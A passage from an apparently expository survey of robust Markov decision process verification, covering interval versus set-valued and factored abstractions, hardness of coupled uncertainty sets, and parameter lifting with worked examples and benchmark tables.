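The benefit grew with dimension in another test, which checked a given temperature controller over 15 steps. For two rooms, the average gap between the bounds was 0.031 with intervals and 0.013 with the set-valued model. For four rooms, the gaps were 0.150 and 0.021. The interval model's upper bound on the probability of failure for four rooms was 14.3% and the set-valued model's was 2.5%, while the reported simulation average showed no failures. The tighter bound took about four times as long to compute and used almost three times as much memory.

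### Does a finer grid close the gap?

Dividing the state space more finely is the usual response to a loose abstraction. Gracia and Lahijanian tried it on a two-dimensional unicycle with 145 noise cells:

| States | Average gap, interval | Average gap, set-valued | Time, interval | Time, set-valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 901 | 0.156 | 0.083 | 0.9 min | 0.8 min |
| 2,026 | 0.064 | 0.033 | 2.8 min | 1.8 min |
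| 3,601 | 0.064 | 0.027 | 9.1 min | 3.0 min |
| 5,626 | 0.048 | 0.020 | 19.3 min | 5.1 min |

On this problem, the set-valued model, with its tighter sets, had a smaller gap with 2,026 states than the interval model had with 5,626. It also needed less than a tenth of the time and memory. The interval model did not improve between 2,026 and 3,601 states.

A finer grid can even make bounds worse, as Gracia and Lahijanian (2026) note in *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions*. They prove that the bounds from set-valued abstractions converge to the true probability as the grid gets finer, for every finite horizon and a broad class of tasks. The same guarantee doesn't hold for interval abstractions whose limits come from counting reachable sets.

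Suppose we extend the six-region pattern to 501 noise cells and 502 regions, where each reachable set still overlaps two neighbouring regions and the failure probability falls evenly from 1 in the first region to 0 in the last. Each interval still runs from 0 to about twice an equal share of the probability, so the adversary can put all the probability in the more dangerous half of the regions. The interval bounds on failure are about 0.25 and 0.75, and adding more regions doesn't tighten them. In the set-valued model, the adversary can shift each portion of probability by only one region, which gives bounds of 0.499 and 0.501.

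Total variation distance doesn't reflect this improvement. In the set-valued model, one allowed distribution puts probability only on odd-numbered regions and another only on even-numbered ones, so the total variation distance between them is 1. The earlier limit of 1 − (1−d)^H then equals 1, which is useless, even though the bounds are tight. Gracia and Lahijanian's 2026 paper therefore uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to travel on average to turn one distribution into another. Moving probability to a neighbouring region adds little to this distance when the regions are small. If the largest Wasserstein distance between two distributions in any row's uncertainty set shrinks to 0, the bounds converge.

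Laurenti and Lahijanian's earlier convergence result for intervals is consistent with this. The endpoints of their intervals are the exact lowest and highest transition probabilities over each cell, which a verifier can compute for simple dynamics such as linear motion with Gaussian noise. Counting reachable sets works for much more general dynamics, but the resulting intervals are looser. The 2026 theorem requires the verifier to know the dynamics exactly, the noise to be bounded, and the next state to have a bounded probability density.

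### Systems made of components

Many systems have several coordinates or parts, each with its own source of randomness. If these sources are independent, the probability of a joint move is the product of the coordinates' individual probabilities. Interval models lose this product structure, even when the verifier computes the interval limits by multiplying the limits for each coordinate.

Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025), in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*, give a small example with two independent parts, which we can read as machines. The first fails with a probability p between 0.2 and 0.6, the second with a probability q between 0.1 and 0.3. Multiplying the limits gives these intervals:

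| Outcome | Interval | An allowed distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 0.02 to 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Only the first fails | 0.14 to 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Only the second fails | 0.04 to 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Neither fails | 0.28 to 0.72 | 0.44 |

In the allowed distribution, the second machine fails with probability 0.18 + 0.24 = 0.42, although its own upper limit is 0.3.

In *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions*, Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti (2025) keep the limits for each coordinate separate and allow only products of the resulting distributions. They call this model an orthogonally decoupled interval MDP and prove that its uncertainty set lies inside the one obtained by multiplying the limits.

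The product form also uses far less memory. A model with seven coordinates of eight cells each has about 2.1 million states, and a full interval row needs two limits for each state. Separate rows for the coordinates need limits for only 56 cells, plus one exit per coordinate. The product form of this model took 2.3 gigabytes, while Mathiesen and colleagues calculate that a full interval model would take 70 terabytes.

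Finding the worst product of distributions is harder than finding the worst distribution in an interval row, because the unknown probabilities are multiplied together. Mathiesen and colleagues solve for one coordinate at a time. For each possible outcome of the first coordinate, they use the usual ordering algorithm to find the worst distribution for the second, and then they find the worst distribution for the first. The resulting bound is valid but can be loose, because the adversary may choose a different second distribution for each outcome of the first coordinate.

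In the two-machine example, suppose the system crashes if exactly one machine fails. If the first fails, the adversary sets q = 0.1 to make the second more likely to keep working. If the first works, it sets q = 0.3 to make the second more likely to fail. With p = 0.6, the crash probability is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. But q must have the same value in both cases, so the true worst case is 0.58, at p = 0.6 and q = 0.1. The multiplied intervals give a bound of 0.70.

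In tests over ten steps, the improvement ranged from almost nothing to more than 17 percentage points. The table gives the guaranteed probability of success, averaged over starting regions. The middle column comes from Wooding and Lavaei's program IMPaCT, which optimises the limits of each joint transition instead of multiplying separate ones:

| Benchmark | Multiplied intervals | Optimised intervals | Product form |
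|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, reach and avoid (2 dimensions) | 0.979 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Robot, reach only (2 dimensions) | 0.881 | 0.890 | 0.889 |
| Car parking (2 dimensions) | 0.213 | 0.213 | 0.269 |
| Building temperature (4 dimensions) | 0.090 | 0.174 | 0.263 |
| Linear system (6 dimensions) | out of memory | out of memory | 0.958 |
| Linear system (7 dimensions) | timed out | out of memory | 0.952 |

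In the second robot task, the optimised intervals did slightly better than the product form, which is possible because the theorem covers only multiplied limits. In the building test, even the product form allows a failure probability of 74% within ten steps, on a coarse grid with five to seven cells per coordinate. The seven-dimensional result took almost four hours to compute.

Mathiesen and colleagues also compared the product form with SySCoRe on the car-parking task over a longer horizon. SySCoRe is a program that uses an ordinary MDP and handles the approximation error separately. After 100 steps, with 2,500 regions each, the average gap between the bounds was 0.020 for the product form and 0.265 for SySCoRe. The product form's gap first grew with the horizon and then shrank. But SySCoRe needs far less memory per region. With 360,000 regions it reached a gap of 0.006 using 115 megabytes,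 while the product form needed 938 megabytes for a gap of 0.007. For a two-dimensional problem with limited memory, a finer ordinary grid may be better.

### Exact products and convex envelopes

Schnitzer and colleagues study robust factored MDPs, in which each component's next state may depend on the action and on selected parts of the current state. One of their examples is a ring of computers, each more likely to fail if a neighbour has failed. They prove that finding the adversary's best choice doesn't require computationally demanding non-linear optimisation, even though the set of allowed products of the components' distributions isn't convex. The adversary's objective is linear in the joint probabilities, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the convex hull of these products, and each corner of the hull is a product of corners of the components' own sets.

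For the two machines, the adversary has only four corners to check. With (p, q) equal to (0.2, 0.1), (0.2, 0.3), (0.6, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.3), exactly one machine fails with probability 0.26, 0.38, 0.58 and 0.54. The maximum is the 0.58 found above. Components with many possible successors have far too many corners for this, so Schnitzer and colleagues also use McCormick envelopes, a standard tool from global optimisation. They replace each product p·q with a new variable h and add linear constraints that the product must satisfy. For example, if p is at least p₀ and q is at least q₀, then (p − p₀)(q − q₀) ≥ 0. Expanding this gives

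h ≥ p·q₀ + q·p₀ − p₀·q₀.

The other combinations of upper and lower limits give three more constraints, and the adversary's problem becomes a linear program of manageable size. The constraints may admit some extra distributions, but the result is still a valid bound. For the two machines, the bound is again 0.58.

Schnitzer and colleagues tested the methods on seven benchmarks, allowing each probability to deviate by 0.025 from its nominal value. These are three of the results:

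| Benchmark | All corners | McCormick envelopes | Multiplied intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft avoiding a collision, guaranteed success | 0.73 (2,536 s) | 0.73 (44 s) | 0.65 (6 s) |
| Two delivery drones, guaranteed success | 0.69 (2,126 s) | 0.69 (191 s) | 0.63 (90 s) |
| Two chains with resets, worst expected steps | 331 (778 s) | 331 (8 s) | 451 (0.6 s) |

The envelopes still matched the exact answer on every benchmark when the allowed deviation rose to 0.1, but the multiplied intervals became much worse. For the drones, they guaranteed success with probability 0.24, compared with an exact value of 0.51. For the chains, their worst expected time was 6,356 steps, compared with 1,020. A chain that fails to advance returns to an earlier state, so runs last for hundreds of steps and a small excess in each row can delay them many times. The largest relative gap in the tests, 900%, came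 from the aircraft, but both guarantees there were close to vacuous, at 0.04 for the exact answer and 0.004 for the multiplied intervals.

### Learning the components from data

A component's behaviour often depends on only part of the state, so one observation can inform many rows. If one drone's movement doesn't depend on where the other is, every flight adds to the same estimate of that movement. The verifier also has fewer probabilities to estimate, so each confidence interval gets a larger share of the permitted error.

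Schnitzer and colleagues measured the savings at a confidence level of 99.99%. They ran an ordinary learner, which treats every joint state separately, for a million simulated trajectories and recorded its guarantee. They then counted how many trajectories the other methods needed to match it:

| Learning method | Aircraft, success of at least 0.50 | Drones, success of at least 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
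| Joint states | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Components, multiplied intervals | 100,000 | 21,000 |
| Components, McCormick envelopes | 60,000 | 1,300 |

For the aircraft, most of the reduction in data comes from learning the components separately, and the envelopes contribute less than a factor of two. For the drones, the envelopes reduce the data needed by a further factor of 16, but the guarantee being matched is only 7%.

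*Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar model from observed transitions of continuous systems with unknown dynamics. The method needs a known limit on how quickly each coordinate's next value can change with the current state and the control input. It uses that limit to widen each observed landing point into a box that covers where the system could have landed from anywhere in the starting region under the same noise. For each coordinate separately, it then counts how many boxes touch each cell and how many lie entirely inside it. On five simulated systems, this gave guarantees up to 25 percentage points higher than a recent interval method and used up to 23 times less memory. Both this method and that of Mathiesen and colleagues assume that the noise is independent across coordinates. If one gust pushes a vehicle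 along two coordinates, the true distribution may lie outside the product set, and the bound is no longer guaranteed to hold.

### Independence between states remains

All these methods still let the adversary choose separately in each state. At best, they reduce each row's uncertainty set to the distributions that some possible system produces in that state, which leaves the rectangular hull. No valid row-by-row method can give a tighter bound than the hull.

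For the vehicle flying laps in a steady wind, the interval model has no impossible rows to remove. Each uncertain row has only two successors, and every push probability the model allows corresponds to a possible wind. Tightening the set for each state therefore leaves the bound over 100 laps at 94.3%.

A finer grid doesn't help with a shared unknown either. For the car of unknown mass, smaller regions reduce the uncertainty about where the car is, but the full range of masses remains possible in every region. The convergence theorem in Gracia and Lahijanian's 2026 paper avoids this problem by assuming an exactly known system.

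Factored models give the adversary the same freedom, even when their estimates come from shared data. Schnitzer and colleagues give each state-action pair its own independent uncertainty set. The learner may use one estimate of a drone's drift for every position of the other drone, but the adversary can still choose strong drift when the two are close and weak drift when they are far apart. In the model of Nazeri and colleagues, the adversary may also choose a new distribution at every step.

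A verifier who inspects the adversary's stored choices should therefore also check each row by itself. If a row that affects the result is impossible on its own, a set-valued or product-form model may lower the bound. Otherwise, tightening the uncertainty sets for individual rows can't lower it.

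## Why is the worst case over a coupled set hard to compute?

A verifier can get a tighter bound than the rectangular hull gives only if it restricts the adversary to one consistent model across all states. Robust value iteration can't do this, because it fixes the worst transition probabilities in each state before the probability of reaching that state is known.

A coin toss sends the earlier robot to one of two places. Its risks of falling there are 0.4 and 0.1 if the floor is wet, and 0.1 and 0.4 if it is dry. The recursion works backwards and uses the worst case for each place separately, which is a wet floor at the first and a dry floor at the second. Both places therefore get the value 0.4, and so does their average. The true risk is 0.25 whether the floor is wet or dry.

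Choosing the worse floor separately at each place doesn't fix the recursion, because the adversary's best choice at one place depends on how likely the robot was to land at the other, and a backward computation hasn't reached that information yet. If the toss sends the robot to the first place with probability 0.7, the wet floor is worse, with a risk of 0.31 compared with 0.19 for the dry floor. If that probability is 0.3, the dry floor is worse.

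The verifier could instead keep one value for a wet floor and one for a dry floor. The first place has the values 0.4 (wet) and 0.1 (dry), the second has 0.1 and 0.4, and a fair coin toss between them gives an average of 0.25 for either floor. Taking the maximum only at the end gives the correct answer for twice the work. But if the unknown is continuous, each state's value becomes a function of it, such as p⁵(1 − p)⁵ for one lap in a steady wind. With many unknowns, the value is a function of many variables, and its maximum is hard to find.

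Coupling can also mean that no single policy is best from every start, even among policies that use the whole history. In an example from Grand-Clément, two states share a parameter p between 0 and 1, and only the first reward counts. The best action in state A earns 1 − p on average. In state B, the controller can play safe and earn 0, or take a bet that earns 2p − 1 on average. If the system starts in B, the controller should play safe, because the adversary would respond to a bet by setting p = 0. If the system starts in A or B with equal probability, playing safe in B guarantees nothing, because A earns 0 when p = 1. But the bet earns 1 when p = 1, and betting half the time in B gives an overall average of 0.25 for every p.

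### How hard each version is

The difficulty depends on the form of the uncertainty set and on whether the policy is given:

| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Worst case of one policy, independent rows | Polynomial |
| Worst case of one policy, finite list of models | Polynomial |
| Best policy for a finite list of models | NP-hard |
| Worst case of one policy, general coupled set | NP-hard |
| Checking a parametric Markov chain, fixed number of parameters | Polynomial |
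| Checking a parametric Markov chain, any number of parameters | As hard as showing that a system of real polynomials has no solution |

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that evaluating a single policy over a general coupled set is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would therefore yield one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) restate the proof in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes*. It starts from an integer program, the problem of deciding whether some choice of n yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of linear constraints. Each variable becomes an unknown transition probability, and the constraints become the coupling between them. A very large reward pushes the adversary to set each probability close to 0 or 1. The model has only one action, so the difficulty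 lies entirely in the adversary's choice. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem also proved that approximating the worst case is NP-hard.

Grand-Clément gives another proof, adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors. It starts from a classic NP-hard problem, deciding whether a round trip can visit each of n places joined by one-way roads exactly once. In the proof, a system moves along the roads with unknown probabilities. The probabilities of moving out of each place sum to 1, and the proof requires the same of the probabilities of moving into it. The average time to return to the start then equals the number of places the system keeps visiting, which is at most n.

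Grand-Clément's version uses discounted rewards, but the construction also works with a deadline. The worst case is then the lowest probability of returning to the start within n − 1 steps. If a round trip exists, the adversary can follow it, and this probability is 0. If the probability is 0, every return takes at least n steps, and since the average return time is at most n, every return takes exactly n. No run can then visit a place twice before returning, because skipping the loop would bring it back sooner. So every run is a round trip, and deciding whether the worst-case probability is 0 means solving the classic problem.

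Even two steps are enough to make the problem hard. Suppose a vehicle visits two of n sites, drawn independently from the same unknown distribution p, and crashes if a given network joins the two. With Aᵢⱼ = 1 for joined sites and 0 otherwise, the probability of a crash is

Σᵢⱼ pᵢ · pⱼ · Aᵢⱼ.

If the adversary spreads p evenly over a clique, a group of k sites that are all joined to one another, the two draws coincide with probability 1/k, and the vehicle crashes with probability 1 − 1/k. By the Motzkin–Straus theorem, the adversary can do no better than to use the largest clique, so computing the worst case also gives the size of that clique, which is NP-hard to find. Checking the corners of the uncertainty set doesn't help, because each corner puts all the probability on one site, and the vehicle then never crashes. The rectangular hull gives a bound of 1 whenever any two sites are joined,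 because it lets the adversary choose a new distribution after the first draw.

This is a safety version of Grand-Clément's proof for sets with a single shared factor, which ChatGPT found. In that proof, every row is the same distribution p, and the rewards depend on which two sites a move connects. If the rewards didn't depend on the next state, the difficulty would disappear.

For a given policy, the worst case over a finite list of models is easy to find, because the verifier can compute the failure probability in each model and keep the highest. Finding the best policy is much harder. For policies that don't randomise, *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves this by a reduction from set partition, the problem of splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums.

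A small safety problem shows how such a reduction can work. Suppose a system enters one of four states with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the controller then chooses a left or a right switch. In one model every left switch causes a failure, and in the other every right switch does. The two failure probabilities add up to 1, so the larger is at least 0.5. A controller that doesn't randomise achieves 0.5 only if its left and right states have equal total probability, for example if it chooses left in the states with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1 and right in the other two. Tossing a coin in every state also achieves 0.5 here, but the paper proves that the general problem remains NP-hard with randomised policies. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows that even finding a nearly optimal policy for a finite list of models can be NP-hard.

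For parametric Markov chains, the relevant complexity class is the existential theory of the reals, which contains the problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The class includes every problem in NP, and all of its problems can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. *On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2019) shows that deciding whether any parameter values raise a reachability probability to a given threshold is complete for this class, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in it. Heck and colleagues note that verification, which means deciding whether no such values exist, is complete for the complementary class, while verifying interval Markov chains takes only polynomial time.

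*The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) cites a proof by Junges, Katoen, Pérez and Winkler that, for a threshold of 1/2, searching for parameter values is just as hard in chains without loops. So loops and long runs aren't the cause of the difficulty here either.

One obstacle is that the worst parameter value may be irrational. Suppose a system fails only if it takes three steps with probabilities p, 1 − p and (1 + p)/2. The probability of failure is highest at p = 1/√3, where it is about 0.192. In an interval model, by contrast, some worst case always lies at a corner of each row's set, and the corners have rational coordinates if the interval limits are rational.

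The problem takes polynomial time for any fixed number of parameters. The difficulty grows with the number of shared parameters rather than the number of states they link. For example, if a car's mass is the only unknown, the problem is easy in theory, even if that mass affects thousands of states.

Some problems are hard even when the adversary's choices are independent, as they are in a rectangular set. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies regret, which measures how far a policy falls short of what another policy would have achieved in the same model. Minimising the worst-case regret over rectangular sets is NP-hard because comparing two policies in the same model couples the adversary's choices again.

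### What exactly requires rectangularity

Grand-Clément also proves that rectangularity is in one sense the weakest assumption under which the recursion works. For any closed, bounded and convex set of models, the recursion gives the correct optimal return for all rewards, discount factors and starting distributions if and only if the set is independent between states. The actions within one state may still be coupled. A version of the recursion that considers only deterministic choices also requires independence between actions.

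The proof uses an intermediate condition. If each transition has a numerical weight, the adversary can minimise the weighted average in each state. The recursion is correct in general only if, for every choice of weights, a single model in the set achieves all these minima at once. In a coupled set, no model does so for some choice of weights, because the minima in different states require incompatible transition probabilities, as with the wet and dry floors.

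A set that isn't convex can fail to be rectangular without breaking the recursion. In an example with a single action, Grand-Clément takes four models that form the corners of a square and adds the model at its centre. The new set isn't rectangular, but the recursion still works because the centre never gives the adversary an advantage.

A similar theorem covers policies. Suppose the uncertainty set is convex and the model has at least two states and two actions. Then every choice of rewards and discount factor has a policy that is best from every starting distribution if and only if the set is independent between states. If the policy must also be deterministic, the set must be independent between actions too.

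These theorems imply that every coupled convex set has some problem on which the recursion fails, but the recursion may still be exact for the problem a verifier needs to solve. For example, it is exact for the vehicle that flies all its legs in the same direction, because the same wind is worst on every leg. The proofs also rely on choosing the rewards freely, including rewards that depend on the next state, whereas in a reachability question the rewards are fixed. Nor do the theorems rule out other efficient algorithms. One exists for the case of a single shared parameter, even though the recursion fails there.

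### Which approximations are safe

The exact worst case is often too hard to compute, so verifiers approximate it. An upper bound on the probability of failure remains valid if they enlarge the uncertainty set, for example to its rectangular hull, but leaving models out can make the bound too low. A search inside the set checks only some of the models, so the worst one it finds can refute a safety claim but can't certify one.

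In practice, too, it is easier to show that some parameter value violates a claim than to prove that none does. Heck and colleagues note that finding a violation takes only a good guess, and that several incomplete search methods handle thousands of parameters. To prove that no value violates the claim, a verifier can give the equations to a constraint solver or use parameter lifting, which encloses the parametric chain in looser models that are easy to check. Heck and colleagues consider parameter lifting the only viable approach for anything but toy examples.

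Failing to find the best policy is much less serious than failing to find the worst-case model, because a mediocre controller with a valid bound on its own worst case is still safe to the level that the bound guarantees. A verifier can therefore use any heuristic to find a controller, as long as a separate method then bounds that controller's risk from above.

This matters for gradient methods, which improve a policy in small steps in the direction that most reduces its worst-case cost. Several papers had claimed that these methods always approach the best policy over any closed and bounded uncertainty set. Kitamura and colleagues refute this with a three-state example that has two actions and only two possible models. The worst-case cost is 0.1 for always taking the first action and 0.505 for always taking the second. A gradient method that starts at the second policy and takes small enough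 steps never moves far from it, because any small change to that policy raises the cost in at least one of the two models.

They also prove that the guarantee holds if each policy has only one worst-case model, or if a robust value exists for each state and action, as it does for rectangular sets. It is still an open question whether the guarantee holds when states are independent but the actions within a state are coupled. The trap leads to a bad controller but not a false certificate, because the worst of two models is easy to compute exactly.

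For larger coupled sets, the computed worst case may be wrong. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) points out that the sets that make the best statistical use of data are often coupled, such as ellipsoids around the estimated probabilities. Its efficient method only approximates the worst case, with an error that scales with a measure of how far the set is from rectangular. If the verifier can compute a limit on that error, adding it to the estimated failure probability gives a valid upper bound; otherwise, the result is only an estimate.

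Kumar and colleagues study sets in which a single budget β limits the total deviation from an estimated model across all rows. They argue that the 2013 hardness proof doesn't apply to these sets, because the proof needs many separate constraints and these sets have only one. The problem could still be hard for other reasons.

Their method rests on a simple description of the worst model. For deviations measured by the square root of the sum of squares, it has the form

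P(t | s,a) = P̂(t | s,a) − b(s,a) · k(t),

where P̂ is the estimated model. The nonnegative numbers b(s,a) divide the budget among the rows. The direction k is the same for every row and determines which next states lose probability and which gain it. A binary search then finds the largest loss of return that the adversary can cause. At each step, the program asks whether any permitted b and k cause a loss of at least λ, and it raises or lowers λ accordingly.

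To answer that question, the program has to find the nonnegative vector that a certain matrix stretches the most. It takes the matrix's main directions of stretching and sets their negative entries to zero, which gives a good vector but not always the best one. In a test with 100-dimensional vectors, this method reached 16.44 and a standard optimiser reached 17.19. If the program misses the best vector, it can wrongly rule out a loss of size λ, and the final worst case is then too favourable. The theorem that the binary search converges quickly assumes an exact answer at each step. In the experiments, the method clearly outperformed random search in the same computing time, but all the methods searched inside the set, so none of them could certify that no worse case existed.

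The binary search becomes exact if it uses an upper bound on the stretching that Kumar and colleagues also give. This bound comes from the matrix's largest eigenvalue and ignores the requirement that b be nonnegative. Even if b has negative entries, the formula describes a model within the budget, so ignoring the requirement can't overstate the worst-case loss. The search therefore finds the true worst case, apart from rounding, in polynomial time. Kumar and colleagues' separate theorem on finding the best policy is less secure, because it relies on one of the convergence results that Kitamura and colleagues refute.

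A verifier still can't apply the method directly to most safety claims. The method assumes discounted returns and requires β to be small enough that no deviation within the budget makes a probability negative. No positive budget meets this condition if any transition in the estimated model has probability 0, which excludes every model with a failure state that the system never leaves. Allowing deviations only on possible transitions would keep the probabilities valid, but rows with different successors could no longer share one direction k, and the formula behind the method would fail.

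## What is gained by keeping parameters that several states share?

If one wind acts on every leg of a flight, the verifier can use that fact to compute a tighter worst-case bound. It can also estimate the wind from all the legs together, which narrows the range of possible winds before the computation starts. Both gains depend on the parameter being the same everywhere.

### Splitting the range of a parameter

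Parameter lifting bounds the worst case of a parametric Markov chain by solving ordinary interval models. The verifier starts with a region, which gives a range for each parameter, and a claim, such as "the system fails with probability below 20%". The method then repeats three steps:

1. Replace each transition formula by the lowest and highest value it takes in the region.
2. Solve the resulting interval model with robust value iteration.
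3. If the upper bound is below 20%, the claim holds throughout the region. If the lower bound is 20% or more, the claim fails throughout it. Otherwise, split the region and start again with each part.

The program can also test single parameter values for a violation along the way. According to Heck and colleagues, the procedure always ends unless the true worst case equals the threshold.

In the three-step chain, the true maximum is 17.5% but the first interval model gives a bound of 29.4%, so the verifier has to split the range of p, which it does at 0.4. For p between 0.3 and 0.4, the bound is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 19.6%, which proves the claim for that part. For p between 0.4 and 0.6, the bound is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 25.2%, which is too high, so the verifier has to cut this part into at least three pieces. The whole proof takes at least six interval models.

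Every intermediate bound is valid, because a region's interval model contains every system in that region. Each parameter value lies in some region, so the largest of the regional upper bounds holds for the whole range. The verifier can stop at any time and report that largest bound.

In the laps example, a steady wind pushes the vehicle towards the wall with probability p on five legs of each lap and 1 − p on the other five. If p lies between a and b, the interval model uses b for the first five and 1 − a for the others. The vehicle then hits the wall in a given lap with probability at most

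b⁵ · (1 − a)⁵ = (b(1 − a))⁵.

| Equal regions | Worst region | Bound for one lap | Bound for 100 laps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 2.8% | 94.3% |
| 2 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.53% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.24% | 21.6% |
| 8 | 0.45 to 0.5 | 0.16% | 14.6% |
| 16 | 0.475 to 0.5 | 0.12% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 0.49375 to 0.5 | 0.10% | 9.9% |

Each region after the first row has a mirror image above 0.5 with the same bound. The true worst case is 9.3%. For a region [a, b] with width w and midpoint m, b(1 − a) exceeds m(1 − m) by w/2 + w²/4, so the looseness shrinks roughly in proportion to the width.

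The regions don't have to be equal. Suppose the verifier has to prove that the risk over 100 laps is below 10%. A program that halves only the undecided regions finishes with 30 regions, while one that halves every region each time needs 64. The 30 regions are widest near 0.3 and 0.7, where the true risk is far below 10% and a loose bound is enough.

A regional bound also covers a wind that changes during the flight, as long as p stays inside the region, because the interval model lets the adversary choose p again at every step. If p varies by no more than 0.05 in total, the worst range is 0.475 to 0.525, and the risk over 100 laps is at most 14.7%.

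Over an unlimited horizon, splitting the parameter range once can turn a vacuous bound into an exact one. Suppose a system alternates between two states until it stops, and it stops safely with probability p in one state and 1 − p in the other, where p can be anything from 0 to 1. For any fixed p, it is certain to stop eventually. The interval model lets the adversary choose a stopping probability of 0 in both states and keep the system running forever, so its bounds on the probability of stopping are 0 and 1. If the range of p is split at 0.5, each region has one state with a stopping probability of at least 0.5, so both regions give exactly 1. Heck and colleagues describe an example of this kind.

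The splitting argument requires a fixed policy. If the verifier chose a new policy for each region, the largest regional bound would not be a guarantee for the real controller, which has no information about which region contains the true parameters. For example, if a left switch is safe only for low values of p and a right switch only for high ones, each half of the range has a safe policy, but no single policy is safe across the whole range.

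### Merging repeated uses of a parameter

Splitting makes up for a loss in the first step, when the interval model discards the information that two formulas contain the same p. Heck and colleagues reduce that loss with what they call the big-step transformation, which rewrites the chain before taking any ranges.

In the three-step chain, the formulas p and 1 − p belong to consecutive states. The transformation replaces the two steps with one step of probability p(1 − p). For p between 0.3 and 0.6, this product lies between 0.21 and 0.25. A single interval model now gives bounds of 12.6% and 17.5%, which match the true range exactly.

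In general, the algorithm picks a state and a parameter and follows the paths from that state that depend on no other parameter, as long as they don't loop. For each state where these paths end, it multiplies the probabilities along each path and adds up the products. The sum is a polynomial in the chosen parameter and becomes the probability of a direct step to that end state. The algorithm then has to find the range of each polynomial over the region.

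Some repeated uses of a parameter lie on parallel paths, and the algorithm moves these to the front. Heck and colleagues give the example of a commuter who takes a bike with unknown probability p and otherwise a bus, which is on time with probability 0.4. Suppose the bike is on time only in a favourable wind, which blows on half the days. If the model draws the wind first, the adversary chooses the bus on good days and the bike on bad ones, so the lowest probability of being on time is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. But the commuter uses the same p whatever the wind. If the model chooses the vehicle first, p occurs only once and the lowest probability is 0.4, which is correct.

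In the lap example, merging the ten legs produces one step with probability p⁵(1 − p)⁵, and a single interval model then gives the exact 9.3% over 100 laps without splitting. The merged step takes a whole lap, so a model with a deadline has to count laps instead of legs.

Heck and colleagues prove that the transformation never loosens the bound for any region. Merging everything into one formula would make the bound exact, but that formula can be exponentially large, so they merge only steps that share a single parameter.

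To test the method, they first searched each model for the worst parameter values they could find. They then asked the program to prove that no value in the region was worse by more than a small margin. These results are for a margin of 0.00001, with limits of one hour and 32 gigabytes:

| Model | Parameters | Without merging | With merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message protocol (nrp) | 100 | out of memory | 1 region, 1 s |
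| Refuelling problem (refuel) | 18 | 2,288,977 regions, 256 s | 1 region, 0.02 s |
| Fault-tolerant circuit (nand), small | 2 | 97,753 regions, 101 s | 57 regions, 20 s |
| Fault-tolerant circuit (nand), large | 2 | 229 regions, 66 s | timed out |
| Ring of processors (herman) | 1 | 19,239 regions, 975 s | 7,965 regions, 655 s |
| Packet retransmission (brp) | 4 | out of memory | out of memory |

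Merging helps greatly when it removes nearly all the repeated parameters, but it doesn't help if it removes none. It can also slow the computation. On a medium-sized version of the circuit, with a margin of 0.0001, merging reduced the number of regions from 361 to 57 but raised the time from 6 seconds to 36 minutes, because the merged polynomials were so large. Even on the message protocol, two of the five parameter regions tested on the five-parameter version ran out of memory with or without merging.

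Merging slightly increased the number of regions in a few of the detailed results, such as from 9,105 to 9,369 on a grid model, although Heck and colleagues write that it never does. They kept only models that at least one version of the program could solve within the hour, so the results don't measure how often the method fails on a new model. A verifier who needs a certificate should also check the final values for each region, since the tests used value iteration with a precision of one in a million.

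The original form of parameter lifting used ordinary MDPs instead of interval models, with one action for each extreme choice of the parameters. The interval version took 1.46 times as long on average, but it handles models that the original can't. When one state had 24 possible successors with unknown probabilities, the original ran out of memory, while the interval version took less than a second even with 32. The interval version also accepts parameters that can only be 0 or 1, such as design options. For a power-management model with 16 such options and two unknown probabilities, it proved a claim about all 65,536 designs in 0.62 seconds, compared with 699 seconds for checking them one at a time.

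### Many parameters and small margins

Halving the range of each of n parameters creates 2ⁿ regions. Cutting each range into eight parts, as in the wind example, produces 64 regions for two parameters, 32,768 for five and about a billion for ten. Heck and colleagues therefore split only four parameters at a time.

The number of parameters still doesn't reliably predict how hard a model is to verify, as the message protocol and the retransmission model show. The margin between the claim and the true worst case can matter more. With a margin of 0.01, the program verified one version of the retransmission model with 5,685 regions in about a second. With a margin of 0.0001 it needed 7,034,485 regions and half an hour, and with 0.00001 it ran out of memory.

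We can estimate this growth for one parameter. Suppose the failure probability has a smooth peak inside the range and falls off by about c·x² at a distance x from it. If the claim lies a margin ε above the peak, the regional bound at distance x may be too high by ε + c·x². The looseness is roughly proportional to the width of the region, so the width can be proportional to ε + c·x² too. The number of regions is then proportional to

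∫ dx / (ε + c·x²) = π / √(c·ε).

A margin ten times smaller therefore requires about √10 ≈ 3.2 times as many regions. On the ring of processors, the number of regions without merging rose from 6,457 to 19,239, a factor of 3.0. With n parameters, the same argument gives a factor of about 10^(n/2), which is 100 for four parameters. A verifier who can accept a claim slightly weaker than the best possible one may avoid almost all of the work.

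### Estimating a parameter from every state that uses it

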